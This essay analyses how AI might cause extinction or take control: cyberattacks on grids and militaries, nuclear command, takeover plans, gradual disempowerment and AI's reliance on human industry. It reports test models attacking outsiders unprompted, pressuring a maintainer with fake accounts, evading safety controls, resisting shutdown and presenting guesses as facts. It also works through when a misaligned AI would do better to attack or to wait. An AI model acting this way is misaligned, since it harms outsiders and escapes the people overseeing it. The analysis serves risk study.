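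Military systems have other protections. Many are not connected to the internet, and firing a weapon often requires a person to carry out a step by hand. But malware can still reach systems that are offline. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, got into an Iranian nuclear plant that was not connected to the internet, probably on a USB drive, and destroyed about a thousand centrifuges. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that military testers had found serious security flaws in nearly all the weapons under development that they examined, and that one team had guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

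The Zero Energy result is therefore strong evidence that an AI could get into many ordinary organisations, including some that supply power grids and armed forces, but weak evidence that it could fire a weapon or cause a long national blackout.

### Real attacks

People are already using AI for serious attacks. Anthropic reports that a group it links to Russian espionage used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malicious software and rewrote it until they could not. Criminals who broke into an energy company claimed they could control car chargers in customers' homes. In most of the cyber operations Anthropic describes, people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, while AI did much of the work in between.

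*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC said that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that AI was making them faster, cheaper and more persistent. Better basic security would still stop many of them.

AI models have also carried out attacks that nobody asked for. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026. Most got in by simple means, such as using passwords left exposed.

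The most troubling case happened in July, when AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and no safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI found no resulting harm. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, it attacked just as often. AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra made similar unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

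These models seem to have been trying to complete their assigned task, and there is no sign that they were seeking power for themselves. The incidents still show that an AI can attack outsiders without anyone intending it to. They make an attempt at a much larger attack more plausible, but they are weak evidence about whether one would succeed against people trying to stop it.

### Nuclear weapons

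Governments keep most details of nuclear command secret, so the public evidence comes mainly from official statements and simulated crises. Militaries use machine learning to identify objects in satellite images and combine data from different sensors, and both can help with early warning and planning. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would help commanders make decisions faster but must never make those decisions for them.

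The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in November 2024. Most nuclear states have now made a similar statement, but none of these pledges includes a way for other countries to verify compliance.

AI could still affect the warnings that leaders receive. The United States tries to confirm a missile attack with two independent kinds of sensor: satellites that detect the heat of a launch, and radars that track the missiles. If a single AI system interpreted the data from both, one error or deception could corrupt both sources of evidence.

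Experiments suggest that language models' advice about nuclear weapons depends on the model and on how researchers set up the test. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models play the leaders of eight imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most unpredictable was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

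Models may be more aggressive when they face an opponent over many turns, as in Payne's simulated crises, than when they answer one question at a time, as in Jensen and colleagues' study. A real crisis would be more like Payne's simulations, although leaders would probably ask an AI for advice instead of letting it decide for them.

In all three experiments, researchers assigned the models a role and told them what was happening. The results matter to governments that might rely on AI for advice, but they do not show what a misaligned AI would do if it were secretly trying to start a war.

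There is no public evidence that any AI has access to nuclear launch controls. Old, isolated equipment provides part of the protection. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in one of its nuclear command systems until 2019. Modern replacements are faster and easier to maintain, but they contain more software that an attacker could exploit. For now, an AI's easiest route to nuclear weapons is probably to manipulate the people who control them or the information those people receive.

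### Could today's systems cause a loss of control?

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, written by more than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio's leadership, concluded that the AI systems of the time were not capable of causing a loss of control. It defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. Its reason was that the systems still fell short on several of the necessary abilities, including long-term planning and getting into real-world systems.

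Later evidence weakens that conclusion most on access to real-world systems. In February, no model had taken over even the easier of AISI's two company networks. By December, two models could reliably take over the harder one, and several other models had accessed real systems without permission.

Models have also become better at hiding their actions. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the best models it had tested at completing a secret task undetected. Anthropic's monitoring caught the model getting around safety controls in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses it checked, always to finish a user's task. But even this rate could mean many incidents for a widely used model. In its August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing recent incidents during cyber tests.

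There is less evidence of progress on the other abilities. Zero Energy took hours, whereas an AI trying to escape human control permanently might have to carry out a plan for months while people worked against it. Palisade Research found in 2025 that some models disabled a shutdown program so they could finish a set of simple maths problems. This shows a tendency to resist shutdown, but the researchers could still turn the models off.

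The February conclusion probably still holds for released models, though with less room for error. In terms of the threshold model, these systems have moved closer to the level at which existing weapons would help them, but nobody has shown that they have reached it. A test in which a model secretly kept control of a network for weeks while a security team searched for it would be much stronger evidence that the conclusion is out of date.

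## Does an AI need to kill everyone, or only to take control?

RAND's doubts about extinction come largely from how hard it would be to kill the last few thousand people. An AI that wanted power might never need to do that. Permanent AI control of the world's governments, industry and armed forces would be an existential catastrophe even with eight billion people alive. The AI could decide later whether to kill them, when they could no longer stop it.

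In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales examines what it would mean for people to lose power to AI. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), he describes AIs ruling over people (domination), leaving people unable to get what they want (incapacitation), or playing the key role in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). AIs could do any of these without killing anyone.

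### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AIs of roughly human ability could defeat humanity, by which he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Many other accounts of takeover assume an AI far more intelligent than any person. Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and asks only whether they could.

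He imagines an AI, built around 2036, that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training it takes far more computing than running it. He assumes 10³⁰ calculations for training and 10¹⁴ calculations a second for each running copy. The computing used for training could therefore pay for:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years

Whoever trained the AI could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each one.

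The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing each one needs. Many recent models do a great deal of computing while they work through a problem. If a human-level AI needed 100 times as much as Karnofsky assumes, there would be three million copies at first, and his argument would rely much more on later growth.

Karnofsky expects that it would mostly be people who spread AIs through the economy, because doing so would be profitable. The AIs would mostly behave well in the meantime, just as people planning a revolution avoid small revolts they would lose. Since people could still shut down the AIs' servers, the AIs would need somewhere safe to operate, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". Human allies might rent the property for them, or the AIs might secretly use a company's servers while appearing to do their jobs. From there they could recruit more people, build military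 equipment and break into other computers until they were ready to fight openly.

He thinks keeping the number of AIs small would not remove the danger, because a single escaped AI would have a world full of computers to copy itself onto and few other AIs competing for them.

The most doubtful assumption is that the AIs would cooperate. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between companies would not help if their AIs sided with each other against humans. But AIs with different goals might treat each other as a bigger threat than people. A commenter on an article by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, argues that a slow takeover would leave time for rival AIs to appear and possibly fight one another. Copies of a single model would probably cooperate more easily, but they would also share weaknesses, so a method for catching one might work on all of them.

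### Rotterdam, 1940

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, replied to RAND that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam on 14 May 1940, after which the Netherlands surrendered. The Observatory counts 1,150 deaths in a country of nine million:

1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%, or one person in about 7,800

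If an AI could take control as easily as it could build a weapon capable of killing everyone, it would not need the weapon. Once in control, it could cause extinction whenever it chose, for instance by ordering some people to kill others, or by having a small group build a weapon under a pretext.

The percentage greatly understates the force Germany used. By 14 May, German tanks had crossed the south of the country and reached Rotterdam. The French troops sent to help had withdrawn, the Dutch air force had been nearly wiped out, and the queen and cabinet had left for London. The Dutch commander, General Henri Winkelman, already had permission to surrender when he saw fit. The bombing hastened the end of a campaign the German army had almost won.

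Bombing alone worked much less well against Britain. Between September 1940 and May 1941, German bombs killed about 43,000 civilians, or 0.09% of the population. That is seven times the share killed in the Dutch example, but no German army had landed, and Britain fought on. An AI without soldiers or robots would be in a position more like Germany's against Britain.

The Dutch could also expect to live under occupation. People who expect to die anyway have little reason to give up. Starting in April 1943, the Jews still in the Warsaw ghetto, who knew that deportation meant death, fought German forces for almost a month with pistols and homemade bombs. An AI that wanted people to surrender would have to convince them that it would let them live, whether or not that was true.

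Events after the Dutch surrender support the Observatory's second point, that killing becomes easier after a conquest. The occupiers murdered about 102,000 of the roughly 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands, with the help of Dutch population records and police. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, came closer to dying out. In 1835, Māori invaders killed perhaps 300 of about 1,700 Moriori and enslaved the rest. By 1862 only about 100 remained, though they have descendants today.

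Allied armies ended the German occupation after five years. If an AI controlled the whole world, there would be no outside army to do the same.

### An attacker that keeps going

A war stops when the combatants run out of weapons or choose to end it, and an epidemic fades when it runs out of people to infect. Survivors can then leave their shelters. An AI trying to kill everyone could search for the survivors, change its methods when one failed, and attack again years later.

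Even a slow search could eventually succeed. Take the 800,000 people who would survive a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity, and suppose an AI found and killed 10% of the remaining survivors every year. Ignoring births, the number left after *t* years would be:

800,000 × 0.9ᵗ

The number of survivors falls to 4,000, about the number that might still revive the species, after 50 years. If births minus natural deaths added 2% to the population each year, reaching 4,000 would take about 62 years. But if the AI found only 2% of survivors each year, this growth would almost cancel out the killing and the search would never end.

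The AI would probably find the easiest targets first, so its success rate would fall. Campaigns against diseases give some idea of how hard the last stage can be. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia ten years later. The campaign against polio began in 1988 and cut cases by more than 99%, but nearly four decades later the virus still circulates in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan that vaccinators struggle to reach. Human survivors would be easier to see than a virus, but they would be hiding deliberately.

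An AI that took over with the world's factories intact could hunt down the last survivors much more easily than one that started with a nuclear war. Taking control first may therefore be more likely to lead to extinction, even though it kills fewer people at the start.

### Dying from side effects

An AI in control might not look for survivors, but *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that the growth of its industry would kill them anyway. The AI might cover the land with power stations and data centres, overheat the planet or take it apart for materials. Unlike a nuclear winter, which people on a remote island can wait out, the loss of a habitable climate would be permanent.

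Waste heat shows how quickly this could happen. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. An industry that released a tenth as much heat as that would use 600 times as much energy as people do now. On standard estimates of how the climate responds to extra heat, it would warm the planet by roughly 20°C, enough to make most places where people now live deadly. Growing 600-fold takes a little over nine doublings, which would take more than three centuries at the pace of the last doubling in human energy use (about 40 years), but under ten years for an industry that doubled every year.

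This calculation assumes the energy comes from nuclear fusion or space. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because they mostly use sunlight that the Earth would absorb anyway.

The wider argument also assumes that the AI has uncontested control, wants almost unlimited growth, can build an industry that grows very fast without human workers, and cares about nothing that requires living people. An AI with a modest goal, or one that preferred to expand in space, might leave the Earth habitable.

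Nate Soares also argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI would have no reason to leave clever opponents alive, particularly ones who might build a rival AI. This reason for killing people is strongest soon after a takeover, because an AI whose control was secure could stop people from building computers without killing them.

### Reasons to spare people

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, thinks an AI takeover would probably kill a great many people but not everyone. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people alive would die on average, and that the chance of human extinction within 300 years would be about 25%.

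His main reason is that a powerful AI would lose very little by sparing people. He estimates that keeping them alive would probably delay its industrial expansion by less than a month, and would reduce the resources it could eventually reach in space by less than a billionth. An AI might accept those losses if it cared about people even slightly, perhaps because of its training, or if it expected to meet other civilisations that would reward it for sparing them. It might still destroy the natural world and keep people in shelters.

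Greenblatt puts the chance of at least slight concern at 85%, and the chance that slight concern would fail to protect people at 20%. It could fail if the AI was too impatient to accept any delay, for example, or if several AIs were racing to expand. Together these figures give:

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or about a 70% chance that slight concern exists and is enough

After some adjustments, he arrives at a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people and 5% for killing during the takeover, for a total of roughly 25%.

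These are guesses, and the first one matters most. A commenter on the post put the chance of even slight concern at 10 to 15% at most, which means it would protect people in only about one takeover in ten. Other critics point out that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy. An AI that valued every extra galaxy as much as the first would give one up only if it valued human survival more. Greenblatt's argument works best for an AI that values each additional galaxy less than the last.

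An AI might also keep people alive because they are useful. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, compares a powerful AI to a dictator who gains more by taxing his subjects every year than by robbing them once. Suppose people produce something the AI wants. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything now, *s* what it gets in each later year once people have little left and little reason to work, and *T* what it could collect every year in tax. If it values next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's, it does better by taxing when:

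δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

If *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, an AI with δ above two thirds would choose taxation. Thompson expects AIs to be patient because they do not age. He also argues that people could move away from a greedy AI if it had rivals, or refuse to produce a surplus until an AI paid in advance. In his model, the worst outcome happens only if the AI is impatient and people can neither punish it nor leave.

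The model is much less reassuring about an AI that can do without human work. Thompson answers that people would still be worth employing on simple tasks while the AI did harder ones. But the AI would gain by taking the land and energy that keep a person alive if they were worth more to it than the person's work. Similarly, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million around 1920 to only about three million by 1960, because tractors and lorries did the same work more cheaply.

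Thompson suggests that people could pay an AI that did not need their work to limit the harm it caused. They would need to have something the AI wanted and could not simply take.

### Weapons as leverage

Existing weapons could be more useful to an AI for making threats than for killing everyone. An AI with only a handful of nuclear warheads could threaten several capitals. 80,000 Hours lists the ability to threaten destruction among the ways an AI might gain power, alongside hacking, money and persuasion. After bombing Rotterdam, the Germans warned the Dutch that they would bomb Utrecht next, and Winkelman surrendered the same afternoon.

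However, nuclear threats have a poor record of forcing countries to give things up. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) examined about 200 cases in which one state threatened another to make it change course. States with nuclear weapons succeeded no more often than states without them. The United States was the only nuclear power when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, but the blockade still lasted almost a year.

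Nuclear weapons have a record of discouraging attack. North Korea is poor and isolated, but its neighbours and the United States are very reluctant to invade it. Karnofsky expects AIs to use weapons similarly, to make their headquarters too dangerous to attack while they grow stronger. People might then hesitate to shut them down even after discovering what they were doing.

An AI that threatened people with existing weapons would have to reveal itself and convince them that it controlled those weapons. People would also have to believe that giving in would keep them safe. If they expected the AI to kill them later, they might attack while they still could. Even so, existing weapons probably do more to help an AI take control than to help it cause extinction, because a threat can work without killing anyone.

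### Losing control without a fight

People could also lose power to AI without any threats or coordinated plan. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people fairly well because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour. If AIs did nearly all the work, people would lose much of the influence that comes from being needed, even if no AI was seeking power.

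Competition would make the change hard to resist. A company that kept people in charge would lose business to one that let AIs make faster decisions, and countries would face the same pressure from their rivals. Companies that had grown rich from AI could then lobby against limits on it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to that of states funded by oil revenue, which have less need to listen to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them.

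Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can join a coup or refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated forces would not have to worry about either. If it then stopped serving people's interests, they might have no way to remove it.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but have little say over where the economy is going, and a worse one, in which AIs outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford to live. The worse outcome could end in human extinction without any attack.

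Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that all humans would lose power if AI were well aligned. People would still own the companies and data centres after wages disappeared, so they would receive the profits, and governments could tax anything AIs earned. He expects power to end up with a small number of owners and officials, who would have strong reasons to keep it and AI advisers to warn them if they were losing it. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe from misalignment.

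His argument depends on those advisers being honest. If the AIs were slightly misaligned, they might give bad advice without planning a takeover, and owners who relied on them might not notice. Davidson finds this version more plausible, though he thinks people would probably use AI to fix the problem before it went too far. *Gradual Disempowerment* is therefore more convincing as a warning about ordinary citizens losing power than about every human losing it.

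Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include many ways for the loss of power to speed up but none for people to slow it down, although new technologies have often provoked opposition and political conflict. He is probably right that people would fight back, but they would have their best chance early, before AIs had replaced most workers and soldiers. Strikes work because employers need workers, and mass protests work partly because soldiers may refuse to suppress them.

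The early stages might be hard to recognise. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs acting alone. If those teams win business while their work drifts away from what people value, influence could shift to AI even though humans still appear to be doing the work. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people, because they may still be able to overrule or replace the systems. Doing so would be much harder for a government that had dismissed the staff who knew how to do the work.

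## Would an AI that destroyed civilisation destroy itself?

AI systems depend on people to make their chips, cool and repair their data centres, and run the power stations that supply their electricity. A disaster that ended industrial civilisation would probably end today's AI systems too. This is why RAND listed the ability to operate without human support as one of four things an AI would need to cause human extinction.

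### From a broken chip back to the mine

Suppose a chip fails in a data centre in Virginia. A technician takes out the server and fits a spare. Once the spares run out, the replacement chip will probably come from Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and its memory will probably come from South Korea. TSMC prints the finest circuits with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. ASML buys parts from about 5,000 suppliers, including mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. The circuits go onto silicon wafers, about half of which come from two Japanese companies. Wafer makers melt the silicon in crucibles lined with very pure quartz, and most of that quartz comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina.

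If any of these links broke, the data centre could keep running for a while. Hurricane Helene closed the Spruce Pine quartz mines in September 2024, but they reopened within weeks and manufacturers had enough quartz in stock. The chips last about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI).

Electricity would run out much sooner. A data centre typically has batteries for a few minutes and diesel for one to three days. After that it needs the grid, and grids need constant attention. In February 2021 a winter storm brought the Texas grid within five minutes of a complete collapse, and operators prevented it by cutting off power to millions of customers. If everyone died at once, most data centres would probably lose power within days or weeks. If a disaster killed a tenth of humanity, the surviving engineers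 might keep the power on, though data centres would have to compete with hospitals and water pumps for it.

An AI that prepared could last longer. About 10,000 current AI chips could run on a large solar farm with batteries, and solar panels last 25 years or more. Suppose the AI started with a million working chips, needed only 10,000, and lost half of those remaining every six years. It would have enough for about 40 years:

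6 × log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 40

But someone would still have to replace the chips and batteries and repair the cooling pumps. A few capable robots could do some of that work until they wore out too.

### Why a patient AI would wait

AI Impacts argues that an AI with long-term goals would destroy itself if it killed the people it depended on. It would have the same reason to avoid starting a nuclear war or a pandemic that left too few people to keep industry going. Unlike the threat of retaliation, this danger would exist even if nobody learned what the AI had done.

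AI Impacts argues that even a very intelligent AI could not be confident of rebuilding the whole supply chain by itself without testing every step. Much of the knowledge behind chipmaking is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job, and other companies have found it hard to copy. Even robots with perfect hands would have to learn these skills.

People have made this kind of mistake. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a glass complex in Arizona designed to supply all their air and food. Microbes in the soil used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and after about 16 months the managers had to pump in oxygen from outside. An AI that had already killed everyone could not get outside help like this.

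How long an AI would wait depends on what it risked by waiting. Let *s* be its chance of keeping itself running if it attacked now, and *s′* its chance if it attacked next year. Let *p* be the chance that it loses its opportunity in the meantime, because people shut it down or a rival AI acts first. If the attack itself is equally likely to work in either year, waiting is better when:

(1 − *p*) × *s′* > *s*

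Suppose waiting another year would raise an AI's chance of running without people from 5% to 10%, but with a 10% risk of losing its opportunity to attack. Its overall chance would be 9% if it waited, so it would do better to wait. If waiting only raised the chance from 90% to 92%, the same risk would reduce it to about 83%, so the AI would do better to attack now, before it was completely self-sufficient. It might also attack long before then if it expected people to replace it. In the first case, a 60% risk of losing its opportunity would leave it with a 4% chance if it waited, slightly worse than the 5% it would have by attacking now. Sotala's "desperate" AIs would be in this position.

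These calculations leave out the option of not attacking. An AI that could get most of what it wanted by working with people would risk losing more by attacking.

### When dependence would not hold an AI back

Some AIs might not care whether they survived. ChaosGPT's user told it to destroy humanity, and a more capable system with that objective could achieve it and then shut down for lack of power. AI Impacts concedes that AI could commit murder-suicide, as some humans do. It adds that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize resources or remove people who might interfere. Such an AI is therefore less likely to try to destroy civilisation without being told to, but someone could still deliberately give it a destructive goal.

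An AI could also care about surviving but miscalculate. Biologists who worked with Claude Mythos 5.1 caught it presenting guesses as facts, and a model that treated guesses about its own supply chain as facts might attack too early. People would still suffer the full force of the first attack, but the AI might then fail before it could hunt down scattered survivors, so this kind of mistake is more likely to cause civilisational collapse than extinction.

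An AI that kept some people at work could attack the rest sooner. It could pay, deceive or threaten its workers. Coercion can work on a large scale. By 1944, foreigners, most of them forced labourers and prisoners of war, made up about a quarter of Germany's workforce. But AI Impacts points out that an AI would need particular specialists in many countries to cooperate, which is harder than winning over a group it could choose for itself. Those specialists would need food, medicine and electricity, so the AI would have to keep much of the ordinary economy running. The result would be closer to permanent disempowerment than extinction, at least until the AI could replace them.

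The simplest way for an AI to avoid destroying itself along with civilisation is to wait until robots can do the work it depends on humans for. AI Impacts suggests that people would more easily notice an AI learning to make chips or run a power grid than notice that it was secretly misaligned. That is probably true if the AI has to hide a factory, but it is much less reassuring if companies automate their factories for profit, because the AI could then get the robots it needed without hiding anything. A reader of the AI Impacts article complained that it overstated the AI's difficulties by not looking for ways round them, and the most important one it missed is waiting for companies to build the robots.

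### How close are robots to running industry?

Robots are still a long way from maintaining the machines that AI runs on. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that, as of February, robots were already delivering food, inspecting remote infrastructure and picking items in warehouses without human control. Amazon's Vulcan handles objects as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, but it calls for a person when it gets stuck.

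Repairs are much harder. One task they considered was connecting the cables inside a desktop computer, which is similar to work that technicians do in data centres. No robot had attempted the whole job. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoid robots plug flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability, but they do this single task on a production line, where the company can arrange everything around them. The closest any robot had come to assembling IKEA furniture was positioning one type of plank while a person drove the screws.

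Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is getting robots to handle new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. Speed matters less, because a robot that works at a quarter of a person's speed, but for 20 hours a day, seven days a week, does as much as a person does in 35 hours, about a normal working week.

Stanford's AI Index found that robots fail about 88% of household tasks, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*. Robots could probably do better in factories, which are easier than homes because their owners can keep them tidy and predictable. But a robot repairing a wrecked power station would face conditions more like those in a home.

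Better AI may help control robots. Anthropic has tested Claude models as supervisors of a separate program that moves a robot arm. The newer models are better at recognising when a movement will fail, and the strongest ones improve results on tasks the program can't do alone. But their supervision still makes results slightly worse on tasks the program can already do.

Humanoids, the most flexible kind of robot, are also very scarce. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 of them in 2025. The United States alone has nearly 13 million manufacturing workers. The world currently makes enough precision gears for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids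 a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that people run the expansion, and mostly leave out robots building more robots.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, has asked several groups how fast AI will progress. In its *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave an average 14% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario. In that scenario, robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than humans, and AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive.

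The 14% is an imperfect forecast of robotics because respondents had to judge several developments together. A world with excellent software but clumsy robots might still seem closest to the rapid scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that even the institute's slow scenario assumes some progress in robotics that people still dispute.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and successful forecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. If they did agree, the median expert expected it to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

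The survey defined AGI as an affordable system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at almost all non-physical work. Such a system could design a chip factory but might still need people to build and maintain it, so industry that could run without people might come later than 2050. But the panel may be too cautious about software. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. One model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

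Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect physical work to change slowly. The median forecast in its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is that the number of construction workers in the United States will fall by less than 1% between 2025 and 2035. That is weak evidence about what robots will be able to do, since an economic boom could create construction jobs even as robots took over some of the work.

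### How fast could a robot economy grow?

Once AI could do all the work, factories could produce robots that built more factories. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast this could happen, using US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. Binder treats robots and chips like any other product and calculates how fast the whole system could grow if all its output went into expansion. Under that assumption, output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

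The start would be slower, because the robots and automated factories don't exist yet. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after AGI arrives, and robot production to reach tens of millions a year within a few years.

Other estimates vary widely. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. *The Industrial Explosion* suggests, by analogy with living things, that the number of robots might eventually double within days or weeks. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that getting a technology to work at scale is far harder than getting it to work for the first few dozen customers. Binder's figure is best read as the fastest an economy using 2017 methods could grow after someone has solved the hard problem of making AI and robots that can replace every worker.

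An economy could grow very quickly and still be unable to survive without people. Binder notes that if humans had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, since everyone could move to the remaining tasks. But an AI that killed everyone would have to do those tasks itself. If only people could maintain the machines that print chips, for example, the AI would lose its supply of new chips however many robots it had. Partial automation would still weaken humanity's protection, because an AI would need to persuade, threaten or keep alive fewer people.

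### Which dangers would suit an AI that wanted to survive?

A weapon's effect on machines matters as much to an AI attacking civilisation as its effect on people. Whether the AI would also destroy itself depends on whether robots can run industry by then.

| Danger | While people run industry | Once robots can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Large nuclear war | Kills workers and wrecks power grids and factories | Still wrecks power grids and factories |
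| Engineered pandemic | Leaves machines intact but without enough people to run them | Leaves both the machines and the robots running them intact |
| Extreme greenhouse gases | Gradually kills the workforce and makes cooling harder | Makes cooling harder, but machines can work in heat that kills people |

A large nuclear war would be a poor choice for the AI in either case. Besides the damage on the ground, nuclear explosions can produce electromagnetic pulses that disable distant equipment, and smoke in the stratosphere would reduce the output of solar panels. A misaligned AI that depended on the grid might even help people prevent a nuclear war. It could still threaten people with nuclear weapons without damaging its power stations, or provoke a small war far from anything it needed.

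A pandemic would be nearly as bad for today's AI systems as a nuclear war, because they depend on the people it would kill. Automation would remove most of that dependence, while the disease would remain just as deadly to humans. An AI could then use the same pathogen and survive, without any advance in biology. Automation would do much less to protect an AI from a nuclear war, unless the AI had shielded enough of its industry to rebuild afterwards.

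## Would making humanity harder to destroy reduce the risk from AI?

If nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens make it easier for an AI to destroy humanity, removing them or defending against them should make it harder. In Scientific American, Vermeer, the RAND scientist, recommends cutting the number of nuclear weapons, limiting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics. He thinks these measures would reduce the risk of extinction "whether from AI or some other cause".

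Of RAND's recommendations, the one on nuclear weapons fits its findings least well. RAND thought nuclear weapons would leave survivors however an AI used them, so smaller arsenals would mainly prevent a global catastrophe or civilisational collapse rather than extinction. Even that would require very deep cuts. The world has gone from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, but in Xia and colleagues' models a war with only 250 could still starve more than 900 million people. To make a severe nuclear winter very unlikely, states might have to cut their combined arsenals to about 50 weapons. They are not moving towards such cuts, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Giving leaders more time to check a warning would be easier, and would help whether a false warning came from a faulty sensor, a human hacker or a deceptive AI.

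Limits on greenhouse gases deal with the scenario that RAND thought could most clearly kill everyone. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, countries agreed to cut their use of one large family of these gases by at least 80% over about three decades. A smaller legal industry would give an AI fewer factories to take over and would make a huge new factory harder to explain. But the agreement leaves out some of the longest-lasting gases.

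### Should people halt AI as well?

Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development. He argues that a shutdown would make sense only if people cared little about AI's benefits, and that they should not give up those benefits to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". But he supports research on AI safety, and he says even people who doubt that AI could cause extinction have reason to support it, because careful development would also prevent smaller, more likely harms.

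The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, calls this a "wait and see" approach and "quite irresponsible". That is a little unfair, since Vermeer wants governments to act on weapons, gases and disease. But apart from safety research, nothing he recommends would change how companies build AI. He also treats a halt as losing the benefits forever. Someone who badly wanted those benefits might still accept a ten-year delay if it made survival much more likely.

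Other critics want governments to be able to stop AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by two MIRI researchers, urges the United States to prepare for international agreements and build the capability to halt dangerous AI activities. Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, calls for an international ban on more powerful AI and says that all other efforts at resilience are "meaningless if humanity goes extinct". He was answering a survey about how people could cope with AI in their work and daily lives. He is right that coping skills would not prevent extinction, but his objection doesn't apply to defences that make extinction less likely.

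*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) raises the opposite worry, that concern about AI will draw effort away from biodefence. It argues that one capable and zealous person with advanced biotechnology could end humanity before superintelligence mattered.

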